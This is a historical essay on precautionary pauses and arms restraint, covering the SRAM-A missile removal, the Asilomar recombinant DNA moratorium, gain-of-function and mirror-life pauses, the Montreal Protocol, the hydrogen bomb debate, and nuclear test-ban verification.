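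On 23 May 1990 the directors of the three American weapons laboratories told a Senate committee that SRAM-A missiles should come off the alert bombers. An Air Force spokesman replied that the SRAM-A was "a safe weapon system" and that new handling procedures kept it safe, according to a Washington Post story in the Roanoke Times (1990). John Nuckolls, the director of the Livermore laboratory, put the odds of an accident at much less than one in 100. *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (Los Angeles Times, 1990) reports his estimate without a time period, so nobody could use it to calculate an expected loss.

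An Energy Department official wanted to wait for a safety study due the next month, but on 8 June Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the Air Force to remove the missiles until the studies were finished. He insisted that the missiles posed no hazard to the public. Stars and Stripes reported in *Bombers’ missiles ordered removed* (1990) that the bombers stayed on alert with longer-range missiles and ordinary nuclear bombs.

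The order therefore reduced the United States' military strength very little, and the Air Force could reload the missiles if the studies showed they were safe. Cheney could act without deciding whether the Air Force or the laboratories were right. If the Air Force was right, the country would have lost the use of one of several weapons for a few months.

A panel of three physicists, chaired by Sidney Drell of Stanford University, reviewed the safety of the whole arsenal that year. Its report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), explains why the experts could not settle the argument with a number. Since 1968 the government had required that a warhead's chance of a premature nuclear explosion be no more than one in a million per accident. The panel thought it physically impossible to confirm such a figure for every kind of accident. Newer computer models, which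 simulated explosions in three dimensions instead of two, had also shown that some warheads were more dangerous than their designers had believed.

The panel recommended placing the burden of proof on "proving the system to be safe". This resembles the strong form of the precautionary principle, but the panel did not require proof of absolute safety, which would be impossible. It acknowledged that there was no clear answer to how safe is safe enough, and advised the government to find the largest sources of danger and remove them. For example, engineers could use a chemical explosive that does not detonate in a fire. If the ordinary explosive in a typical warhead went off, it could contaminate about 100 square kilometres with plutonium, and the cleanup would cost at least half a billion dollars.

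The panel also found a gap in Cheney's measure. The missiles were still in the reserve stockpile, so crews would load them again in a crisis, when people would be hurried and accidents more likely.

By the end of 1990 Cheney had permanently banned loading the missiles on alert bombers in peacetime (National Security Archive, 2022). In September 1991 President Bush took all the bombers off alert and cancelled the missile's successor (Kidder, 1991, *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*). According to the Air Force Test Center, the safety checks had found cracks in some of the rocket motors, which might have exploded on launch. This was a different fault from the one that had worried the laboratories.

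The measure had only small drawbacks, but it took sixteen years to adopt. In 1974 a vice president of Sandia, one of the three laboratories, wrote to the government that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed safer parts or retirement. A history by William Stevens, a Sandia safety official, published by the National Security Archive, describes the response as "mostly delaying actions". Officials acted only after a senator took an interest, the laboratory directors testified and the Washington Post published the story. The end of the Cold War had also made the missiles less important, so the military gave up less in 1990 than it would have in 1974.

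### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists make recombinant DNA by cutting genetic material from different organisms and joining the pieces. They then usually put the result into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can turn human cells cancerous in a dish, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut. Microbiologists who heard of the plan feared that the bacteria might spread the virus's genes to people, and Berg called off the experiment.

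By 1973 other researchers had made the technique much easier, and biologists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The academy turned to Berg. M.J. Peterson (2010) recounts in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that Berg's group met for one day in April 1974 and sorted experiments by how dangerous they seemed. All its members wanted colleagues to stop giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and to stop experiments with animal viruses. They disagreed about experiments that inserted random pieces of animal DNA, which covered a much wider range of work.

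They published their appeal in Science and Nature in July 1974. They asked scientists everywhere to defer the most dangerous experiments, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines and convene an international conference. The moratorium therefore had a way to end from the start. It was also voluntary, although the Medical Research Council made it close to compulsory in Britain, where smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory the year before and killed two people.

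### Asilomar and its dissenters

About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Most were molecular biologists, and 16 were journalists. Some feared that calling any experiment hazardous would turn the pause into a permanent ban, while others feared that governments would impose a ban if scientists seemed careless.

The two best-known dissenters thought the Asilomar conference was going too far. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015), James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, warned against regulating risks that nobody could quantify. They thought regulation might bring the police into the laboratory. Yet Watson had signed the 1974 appeal, and so had accepted a temporary pause on the same thin evidence.

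Andrew Lewis, a virologist at a government institute, dissented in the opposite direction. He had made hybrids of SV40 and a human virus and tried to keep them from laboratories that could not handle them safely. At Asilomar he argued in a minority report that scientists needed more data before doing any recombinant DNA work.

Watson and Lederberg wanted evidence before restricting the experiments, and Lewis wanted evidence before allowing them. Berg later recalled that the debate changed direction when somebody suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting safeguards to match. The participants no longer had to choose between banning the field and leaving it unrestricted. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment and a list of experiments that nobody should do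 yet.

| Estimated risk | Main safeguards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; enclosed cabinets for work that makes sprays | Putting frog DNA into bacteria |
| Moderate | Gloves; air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards; bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory | Putting mammal DNA into bacteria |
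| High | Air locks, showers and treated waste; bacteria confined to the laboratory by their own biology | Making some dangerous bacteria resistant to more antibiotics |
| Too high for now | None considered adequate | Copying toxin genes, or DNA from highly dangerous microbes |

The ranking was partly guesswork. Mammal DNA ranked above frog DNA because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Berg and colleagues called the rankings "interim assignments", to be revised "upward or downward", and wanted safeguards to be stricter at first than later.

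They also wanted biologists to design bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, an idea that Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, had championed. Such bacteria would protect people even if a worker made a mistake. The NIH later adopted a standard that allowed no more than one in 100 million of the bacteria to perpetuate the inserted DNA outside laboratory conditions. A spill of a billion bacteria would leave at most about ten that could do so.

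### How the rules relaxed

The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They followed the same plan as the Asilomar statement but were stricter in places, and they banned several kinds of experiment. They applied only to researchers with federal funding, because the NIH enforced them by threatening to withdraw grants.

New evidence then made the experiments look safer. In 1977 infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the weakened laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, could not easily start an epidemic. That year biologists also discovered that animal genes contain long interruptions, which bacteria cannot edit out. A random piece of animal DNA was therefore unlikely to make a bacterium produce a working animal protein.

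The government also paid for a direct test. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, at the NIH, put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria did not infect the mice, whether fed to them or injected. Some of the recombinant DNA could cause infection when injected directly, but much less effectively than the natural virus. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in Nature that the experiments had not covered all the risks.

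The NIH relaxed the rules in stages. A revision that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments, and one in 1980 moved most work with E. coli K-12 to the lowest level of containment. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had helped organise Asilomar, and Allan Campbell proposed making the remaining rules voluntary. The NIH simplified the rules in 1982 but kept them compulsory for the researchers it funded.

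Relaxing the rules in stages also produced evidence that a ban could not have. Each time more laboratories did more experiments under lighter safeguards, biologists could see whether anybody fell ill. No known epidemic has come from this work, even though recombinant DNA is now routine in thousands of laboratories and in factories that make insulin. The fear of an epidemic was probably unfounded for most of the experiments, but the precautions were also modest. The moratorium held researchers up for a few months and expensive containment for a few years, but they could do much of their work in the meantime.

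The evidence had limits, however. Susan Wright, a historian of science, later argued that participants at the 1976 and 1977 meetings had narrowed the question to whether K-12 could cause an epidemic. They gave less attention to the risks to laboratory workers, to other bacteria that might pick up the DNA, and to uses of the technique beyond K-12. The experts may have been right that an epidemic was unlikely, but that didn't resolve the questions about these other risks.

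### Who chose the question

Critics had made a similar complaint about Asilomar. The participants discussed how to do the research safely, but not whether to do it or who should decide. Baltimore told them at the start that biological weapons were not on the agenda. M.J. Peterson reports that the organisers invited Jonathan Beckwith, a member of the radical group Science for the People. He could not come, and they turned down the junior colleague he suggested because they wanted senior scientists.

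The agenda at Asilomar left out weapons. Participants were afraid that they might "inadvertently create diseases", as Cobb (2025) puts it in *Money and murder*. But the Soviet Union, which sent scientists to the meeting, was then expanding a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering to make diseases deliberately. Though discussing weapons at Asilomar would probably not have stopped that programme, it might have alerted governments to a danger that no laboratory safeguard could reduce.

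Commercial interests were another omission. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique, which Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had developed. Boyer helped found the company Genentech in 1976. The NIH guidelines did not bind companies, even though Berg and colleagues had warned that large-scale production might cause serious problems.

The NIH also paid for the research it was regulating, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had both made nuclear weapons and judged the safety of its tests. Biologists had some reason to prefer their own rules. In 1977 Congress considered several bills to regulate the research, and scientists lobbied against them. None of the bills passed, but in 1978 the government added more people from outside science to the NIH's advisory committee.

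Cambridge, Massachusetts, showed that outsiders could competently judge whether recombinant DNA research should proceed. In July 1976 its council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a review board of residents with no stake in the research. After hearing from both sides for several months, the board recommended allowing the experiments under the National Institutes of Health rules with some extra safeguards. The city wrote this recommendation into law in February 1977. The residents reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists, but critics had less reason to suspect them of self-interest.

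### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

The compromise at Asilomar worked partly because biologists could use weakened bacteria without spoiling their experiments. Such a compromise is much harder when an experiment is meant to find out what would make a virus more dangerous. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

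Supporters said such work could show which natural strains to watch and help prepare vaccines. Opponents said an escape could start the pandemic the research was meant to prevent. The dispute has led to three pauses with different conditions for ending.

| Pause | What was supposed to happen before it ended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause, 2012–2013 | Public discussion and a review of the rules by governments | Both took place, without agreement on the risk |
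| US funding pause, 2014–2017 | A study of risks and benefits, then a new funding policy | Both appeared, without a reliable probability of an accident |
| US executive order, May 2025 | A new oversight policy within 120 days | The deadline passed without one |

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would pause the work for 60 days. They ended the pause a year later, in January 2013, saying it had achieved its aims, but asked colleagues in countries that had not yet set conditions for the work to keep waiting. The researchers had promised time for discussion, not new evidence, and they decided for themselves when the discussion had gone on long enough.

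The US government began the second pause in October 2014, after several accidents in its own laboratories. Workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox had turned up in a storeroom on the NIH campus. The White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air among mammals. It asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily.

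The experts' estimates of the risk differed by many orders of magnitude. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby calculated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory had a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of starting a pandemic. That meant between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year, depending on how many people the pandemic killed. Fouchier answered that their accident rates came from laboratories with weaker safeguards than his, and he calculated a much lower probability.

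The government commissioned a study from a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific. The study, about a thousand pages long, compared the risks of different experiments but found too little information on how often laboratory workers make mistakes to predict the accident rate, which Lipsitch and Fouchier disagreed about. In December 2017 the government ended the pause and set up a panel to review proposals one at a time. The panel examined only a handful of projects in the following years.

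Researchers could have collected useful evidence about human error without making any dangerous virus. They could have required laboratories to report every mistake, or watched how often trained staff broke procedure when handling harmless microbes. The three-year pause was long enough to begin such studies. But the government had asked for an assessment of existing knowledge, and when the assessment found that the key data did not exist, the government did not extend the pause to allow time to collect them.

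The third pause followed years of argument over whether Covid-19 had come from a laboratory. President Trump's order of 5 May 2025 stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the White House replaced a policy that was due to take effect the next day. It also ended such funding in China and other "countries of concern". That summer the NIH suspended dozens of projects, some on tuberculosis. Scientists complained that the definition was too vague for them to tell which experiments it covered.

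The new policy was due by early September 2025. The order tied the end of the pause to the policy's release rather than to a fixed date, so the pause grew longer when the policy was late. The 2012 pause had the opposite weakness, since the researchers could end it whenever they chose. A government can avoid both problems by stating in advance what happens if the review is late. For instance, the pause might continue for the most dangerous experiments and end for the rest.

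### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and some use them in drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be a cell built entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody had come close to making one when 38 scientists warned against it in Science in December 2024.

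The warning, by Kate Adamala and colleagues, came with a technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect or destroy a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. The bacterium could not digest many ordinary nutrients, but it might live on simple ones, such as glycerol, that have no left or right form. The group feared lethal infections in people, animals and plants, with no natural check on their spread.

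Adamala had worked towards mirror cells before giving up the project. The group thought that making one was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. This is a strong precautionary rule with a burden of proof, but following it now sacrifices little because no company or patient depends on mirror bacteria. Collingridge's dilemma is also less severe than usual, because the people best able to build the technology have warned about it before anyone has invested much in it.

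The dissenters mostly object to how far the restrictions might reach. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou makes mirror-image enzymes, has defended research on mirror molecules and thinks a complete mirror organism is a long way off. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist in Texas, compared acting now to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. This is a weak argument against banning mirror organisms, since society would lose little without them, but a better one against banning mirror molecules, which already have medical uses.

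It is therefore hard to decide where research should stop. At a meeting in Manchester in September 2025, scientists broadly agreed that nobody should make a mirror cell but disagreed about mirror ribosomes, the machines that would build mirror proteins. A mirror ribosome cannot reproduce and could make useful drugs, but it would also remove one of the largest obstacles to building a mirror cell. If only the cells were banned, researchers could still complete nearly every step towards making one, but banning the ribosomes too would hinder work on those drugs now.

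Researchers can test some of the danger without creating a mirror bacterium. They can expose immune cells to mirror proteins and sugars, and check whether ordinary bacteria can live on nutrients that have no left or right form. A strong response from the immune cells would weaken the warning. These tests cannot show how a whole mirror bacterium would behave in a forest or a lung, so they are more likely to strengthen the case for restraint than to end it. At the start of 2026, restraint was still voluntary, and no treaty dealt specifically with mirror life.

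### The Montreal Protocol

Governments can also build revision into a binding agreement. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were rising into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring, which no model had predicted.

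When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, scientists disagreed about what caused the ozone hole. Some blamed chlorine, while others blamed changes in air movement or in the sun's activity. Instruments on an American research plane flying through the hole that month showed that ozone fell sharply where a form of chlorine was abundant. The team announced its first results two weeks after the signing.

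The original Montreal Protocol was a compromise. It required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Because CFCs stay in the air for decades, atmospheric chlorine would have kept rising even with full compliance. Companies had time to develop substitutes, and poorer countries had ten more years to comply.

The protocol required governments to reassess the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, using reports from panels of scientists, engineers and economists. If countries could not agree unanimously, a two-thirds majority could change the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and the change would bind every member without further ratification. Adding a chemical was harder, because each country had to accept it separately.

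As the evidence against CFCs grew, governments that had agreed to halve them decided to abolish them. In 1990 they set a deadline of 2000, and in 1992 they brought it forward to 1996 for industrial countries. They allowed exceptions where substitutes were not ready, notably for asthma inhalers. If the research flights had shown that chlorine was not destroying ozone, governments could have used the review to loosen the controls, though companies that had already replaced their equipment would not have recovered what they spent.

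CFCs were an unusually easy case in some respects. A small number of companies made most of them, and DuPont, the largest, could expect to sell the replacements. Inspectors could track the chemicals through trade, and scientists could measure them in the air. In 2022 the scientific panel projected that the ozone layer over Antarctica would return to its 1980 condition by about 2066.

The reviews also revealed a harm that the protocol had helped to cause. Many companies had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. At a 2016 meeting in Kigali, the members agreed to reduce hydrofluorocarbons as well.

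## Restraint among rivals: the hydrogen bomb and the test ban

A country that gives up a weapon before its rival does risks losing a war, which is far worse than losing some sales, the risk a country took by giving up CFCs before its neighbours. A government may therefore refuse a precaution that it would gladly take if its rival took it too.

Suppose two rivals, A and B, are each deciding whether to build a new weapon. In each pair of numbers, the first is the value of the result to A and the second is its value to B.

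| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both would rather hold back together than build together. But whatever B does, A does better by building. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B builds. B is in the same position, so both build and get 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

An agreement can change the result if each side is likely enough to discover the other's cheating. Suppose B has a chance d of discovering A's secret programme in time to build the weapon too. Cheating then gives A an average payoff of 4 − 3d, which is less than the 3 it gets for holding back if d is more than one third. The agreement can therefore hold even if B would probably not discover the cheating in time.

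The outcome also depends on the zero, A's payoff for holding back alone. If A's existing weapons would protect it against B's new one, that payoff might be 2 instead, and A would no longer have to build just because B did. Much of the argument over the hydrogen bomb and the test ban was about the chance of detecting cheating and the danger of being the only one to hold back.

### The plan of 1946

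Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, warned in September 1944 that the American and British lead in atomic weapons would last no more than three or four years. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they thought only international agreements could provide security after that. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for such control made between July 1944 and June 1946.

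The most detailed proposal was the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, named after Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who later became the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas. The report proposed that an international authority own and run every dangerous activity. According to the Carnegie Endowment, these included all uranium mining, processing and enrichment. Countries could still do safer work, such as research with small reactors.

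The report recommended ownership because inspection seemed unlikely to work. If countries could enrich uranium for power stations, inspectors would have to find out whether some of it was going into bombs. If only the authority could enrich uranium, a national enrichment plant would be a violation whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no single government could seize them all.

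President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties for violators, and according to a history published by Y-12, an American uranium plant, he wanted no country to be able to veto them in the Security Council. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. Five days after Baruch's speech of 14 June, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that countries first ban and destroy all atomic weapons and then discuss controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

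Each side's plan required the other to take the first risk. Baruch's would have made the Soviet Union open its territory and stop its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have made the United States destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. In December the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and the talks then stalled.

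Historians disagree about why the plan failed. Some blame Baruch's changes, as Acheson partly did. Acheson thought the dispute over the veto was pointless because no vote could punish a great power without a war. Others blame the American insistence on keeping the bombs until last, or the two bombs the United States exploded at Bikini that July, during the talks. Still others think Stalin wanted his own bomb and would have rejected any plan that stopped him from building one.

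The evidence best supports the third explanation. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and Soviet diplomats objected to international ownership as well as to the loss of the veto. Removing Baruch's additions would therefore probably not have won Soviet agreement. But the United States never offered terms that would have protected the Soviet Union during the transition, so the failure does not show that every form of control was impossible. *Baruch Plan* describes how Americans came to see the offer as proof of their own good intentions and blamed the Soviet Union for the arms race.

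### The committee's case against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, sooner than most American officials had expected. The AEC asked its scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super".

The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought an effort to build the hydrogen bomb, or Super, had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. None of the eight members present recommended making it, though they wanted more uranium and plutonium and more atomic weapons for the battlefield. They argued that the Super was different because its power had no upper limit, since adding more deuterium, which was cheap, would always make a larger explosion. They therefore thought it would be useful mainly for killing civilians.

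Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build the Super. They did not expect an American programme to deter the Soviet Union from starting its own. If the Soviet Union used one, they wrote, American retaliation with atomic bombs would be "comparably effective". In terms of the payoff table, they thought holding back alone was worth much more than zero.

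Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the weapon more strongly, as "an evil thing considered in any light", but made the commitment depend on other countries, proposing that the president invite all nations to pledge not to develop it. Even without inspectors, other countries would probably detect an advanced programme when it reached a test. The whole committee had concluded that only a test explosion could show whether a design worked, so a country that broke the pledge could not finish the weapon in secret, although it could do the calculations.

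The committee made one serious mistake about the technology when it saw "no chance" that smaller hydrogen bombs would be an economical alternative to fission bombs. They became the standard warheads of the large arsenals because they give a bigger explosion for their weight. That weakens the claim that the weapon would be useful only for destroying whole cities, although most of these warheads are still many times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

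### Truman's decision and Bush's proposal

Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Lewis Strauss led the campaign for the hydrogen bomb. Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, went to Washington in October 1949 to lobby for it. He and Teller feared that Soviet physicists were already working on it and might finish first. Strauss, then one of the AEC's five commissioners, wrote to Truman that the country must be "as completely armed as any possible enemy", and that a government of atheists would not give up a weapon on moral grounds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the defence secretary that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the bomb.

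Three of the AEC's five commissioners opposed going ahead with the hydrogen bomb. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the AEC told Truman that it could not finally settle the question itself. On 31 January 1950 he met his three main advisers on the question for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when they told him yes, he decided that the United States had no choice. Two days later British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, which made the fear of falling behind seem more justified.

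Truman asked whether the Soviet Union could build the bomb, but he also needed to know whether it would do so if the United States offered a mutual ban, and whether American atomic bombs would deter it. His advisers had little evidence on either point, and nobody tested the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had suggested.

The committee's advice later hurt Oppenheimer. At the 1954 hearing on his security clearance, he testified that the members had told the commission their opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent". According to Time's *National Affairs*, a lawyer then asked whether the statement he had signed said the bomb should "never be produced", and Oppenheimer admitted that it did.

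Bush made a last attempt to delay the weapon in 1952, when he and Oppenheimer belonged to a panel advising the State Department on disarmament. The first full test, called Mike, was due on 1 November, three days before a presidential election. Bush asked Acheson, by then secretary of state, to postpone it so that the next president could first propose an agreement banning such tests. He later called such an agreement "self-policing", because everyone would notice a violation. The delay would have lasted a few months and required no inspectors. Officials answered that the Soviet Union might use the time to catch up, and Mike went ahead on schedule with a yield of about 10 megatons.

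### What restraint might have achieved

Soviet records opened since the late 1980s support Truman's advisers on one point, because they show that the Soviet Union had begun work on fusion weapons before Truman made his decision. Soviet physicists were studying these weapons by 1946, and in 1948 the government set up a group that included Andrei Sakharov, partly because of what Fuchs had reported about American work. In February 1950, less than a month after Truman's announcement, the government ordered the physicists to build two designs. Truman's decision may have sped up the programme.

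Sakharov, who later became a dissident and won the Nobel Peace Prize, thought unilateral American restraint would have achieved nothing. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen it as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have gone ahead with the hydrogen bomb either way. By then he had no reason to flatter American hawks, but he was judging the intentions of leaders he had not known well in 1949.

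The United States could probably have postponed the Mike test by a few months, or even by a year or two, without falling behind the Soviet Union. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. The first Soviet test with a substantial fusion component, in August 1953, yielded about 400 kilotons, less than the 500-kiloton fission-only bomb that the United States had exploded two weeks after Mike. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb that worked like Mike until November 1955.

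The records therefore weaken the majority's hope of leading by example, but support its claim that the United States could safely wait. They cannot show how the Soviet Union would have answered a proposal for a mutual test ban, because it never received one. Stalin died four months after the Mike test, and his successors accepted a halt to testing within six years.

### Telling explosions from earthquakes

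By 1958 fear of fallout had made a test ban popular, and the United States and the Soviet Union asked scientists whether violations could be detected. The Conference of Experts, with delegations from four Western and four communist countries, met in Geneva in July and August.

The experts had little trouble with explosions in the air, because these spread radioactive debris that aircraft can collect. Underground explosions leave their debris in the rock and shake the ground much as earthquakes do. Seismologists can often tell an explosion from an earthquake by the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every seismometer should be away from the source, while an earthquake pushes some areas and pulls others. But the first movement from a small event can be too faint to read.

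The experts proposed about 170 monitoring stations on land and ten on ships. They expected this network to identify most earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton underground explosion, leaving between 20 and 100 such events a year that could be either earthquakes or explosions. Inspectors would have to visit some of those sites. The three nuclear powers stopped testing that autumn and began negotiating a treaty on this basis.

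New data soon undermined the agreement. The experts had relied mainly on one American underground test. In January 1959 the United States reported that further tests had produced weaker signals than expected, so the network would perform as promised only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, rather than 5. Soviet delegates suspected that the Americans were looking for a way out. The correction was scientifically sound, but it came from a government in which the AEC and the military opposed a ban.

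Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then described a way to cheat. A bomb that explodes in close contact with rock crushes it and sends out a strong shock. In a large enough cavity, the gas from the explosion expands before it reaches the walls and presses too gently to crush them. Latter calculated that this method, known as decoupling, could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 300, making a 300-kiloton bomb look like a 1-kiloton one. Hans Bethe, who favoured a ban, had to explain the theory to the Soviet delegation in Geneva, and later recalled being embarrassed.

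The cavity's volume must grow in proportion to the bomb's yield, which limits the method. By a common estimate, a 1-kiloton bomb needs a spherical cavity about 50 metres across in salt, so a 20-kiloton bomb would need one about 136 metres across. To dig the larger cavity, a country cheating on the ban would have to remove more than a million cubic metres of salt without anyone noticing. In 1966 American scientists exploded a small nuclear bomb in a Mississippi salt cavity, which reduced the seismic signal by a factor of about 70. Latter was right about the principle, but the reduction was much smaller than he had predicted.

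### The number of inspections

Because of the remaining uncertainty, the two governments argued over how many inspections to allow each year. The United States wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory in 1960, but had lowered its demand to seven by early 1963. The Soviet Union offered two or three. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies, and he had reason to hide that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Americans had feared.

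The table compares the two sides' numbers by showing the chance that inspectors would find at least one secret test in a year. It assumes that ten of the year's unexplained events are secret tests, that inspectors choose sites at random, and that they always recognise a test.

| Inspections a year | Among 100 unexplained events | Among 30 unexplained events |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (Soviet offer) | 27% | 72% |
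| 7 (American demand in 1963) | 53% | 96% |
| 20 (American demand in 1960) | 90% | Nearly 100% |

With 100 unexplained events, going from three inspections to seven raises the chance of detection from below the one-third threshold in the payoff example to above it, so the disagreement mattered. But better seismometers would leave fewer events unexplained, and three inspections could then achieve more than seven did before. American research had already begun to reduce the estimated number of unexplained events, which is partly why the United States could lower its demand.

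Neither government could easily make the last concession on the number of inspections. Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and many senators thought even seven inspections were too few. Khrushchev believed American negotiators had led him to expect agreement on about three, and felt humiliated when they asked for more. The two sides also never agreed on how large an area the inspectors could search or what equipment they could bring.

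### The treaty of 1963

The moratorium had meanwhile collapsed. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 after months of secret preparation. The United States exploded a bomb underground two weeks later, but was not ready for a large series of atmospheric tests until the following April. Many American officials saw this as confirmation that an informal halt favoured the side more willing to break it.

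In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow set aside the dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the treaty's ban. The treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 5 August, bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It permits underground tests if no radioactive debris leaves the country that conducts them. Each country relies on its own instruments to catch violations and can withdraw with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests.

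The technical dispute thus limited the ban to tests that everyone agreed they could detect. The ban ended most of the fallout but did little to slow weapons development. To win the Joint Chiefs' support, Kennedy promised a vigorous underground programme and readiness to resume atmospheric tests if the Soviet Union cheated. The United States carried out more than half of its 1,030 tests after signing. France and China refused to join, and China continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

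Seismology was only one obstacle to a wider ban. Eisenhower had offered a ban on atmospheric tests alone in 1959, and Khrushchev had turned it down. He accepted a similar arrangement only after the Cuban missile crisis and a bitter split with China. Better seismometers would not have satisfied Teller either, because he wanted to keep testing to develop new weapons.

A later technical dispute ended better. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts that the treaty stalled in the US Senate amid accusations that the Soviet Union was exceeding the limit. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured an explosion at the other's test site. The measurements helped show that rock under the main Soviet site carried seismic waves better than rock in Nevada, which had made Soviet bombs look larger than they were. The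 treaty came into force in 1990.

### Moratoria without a treaty in force

Gorbachev unilaterally stopped Soviet tests in August 1985 and let American seismologists set up instruments near the main test site, but the Reagan administration kept testing, and he resumed after 18 months. He stopped tests again in October 1991, as the Cold War was ending. Congress imposed a pause on American testing the following year, and the last American test took place in September 1992. France and China stopped in 1996, when the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature.

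That treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), 188 countries have signed, but nine of those 44, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A global monitoring network is already working, but short-notice inspections, which were designed for the small, ambiguous events that held up negotiators in 1958, cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

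One American objection to the treaty is that weapons might become unreliable without testing. Plutonium ages, parts wear out, and each replacement differs slightly from the part tested before 1992. The United States relies instead on computer simulations, inspections of dismantled warheads and "subcritical" experiments, which compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. In 2006 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, found that the plutonium in most warhead types should last at least a century, though in 2019 it called for more research on ageing.

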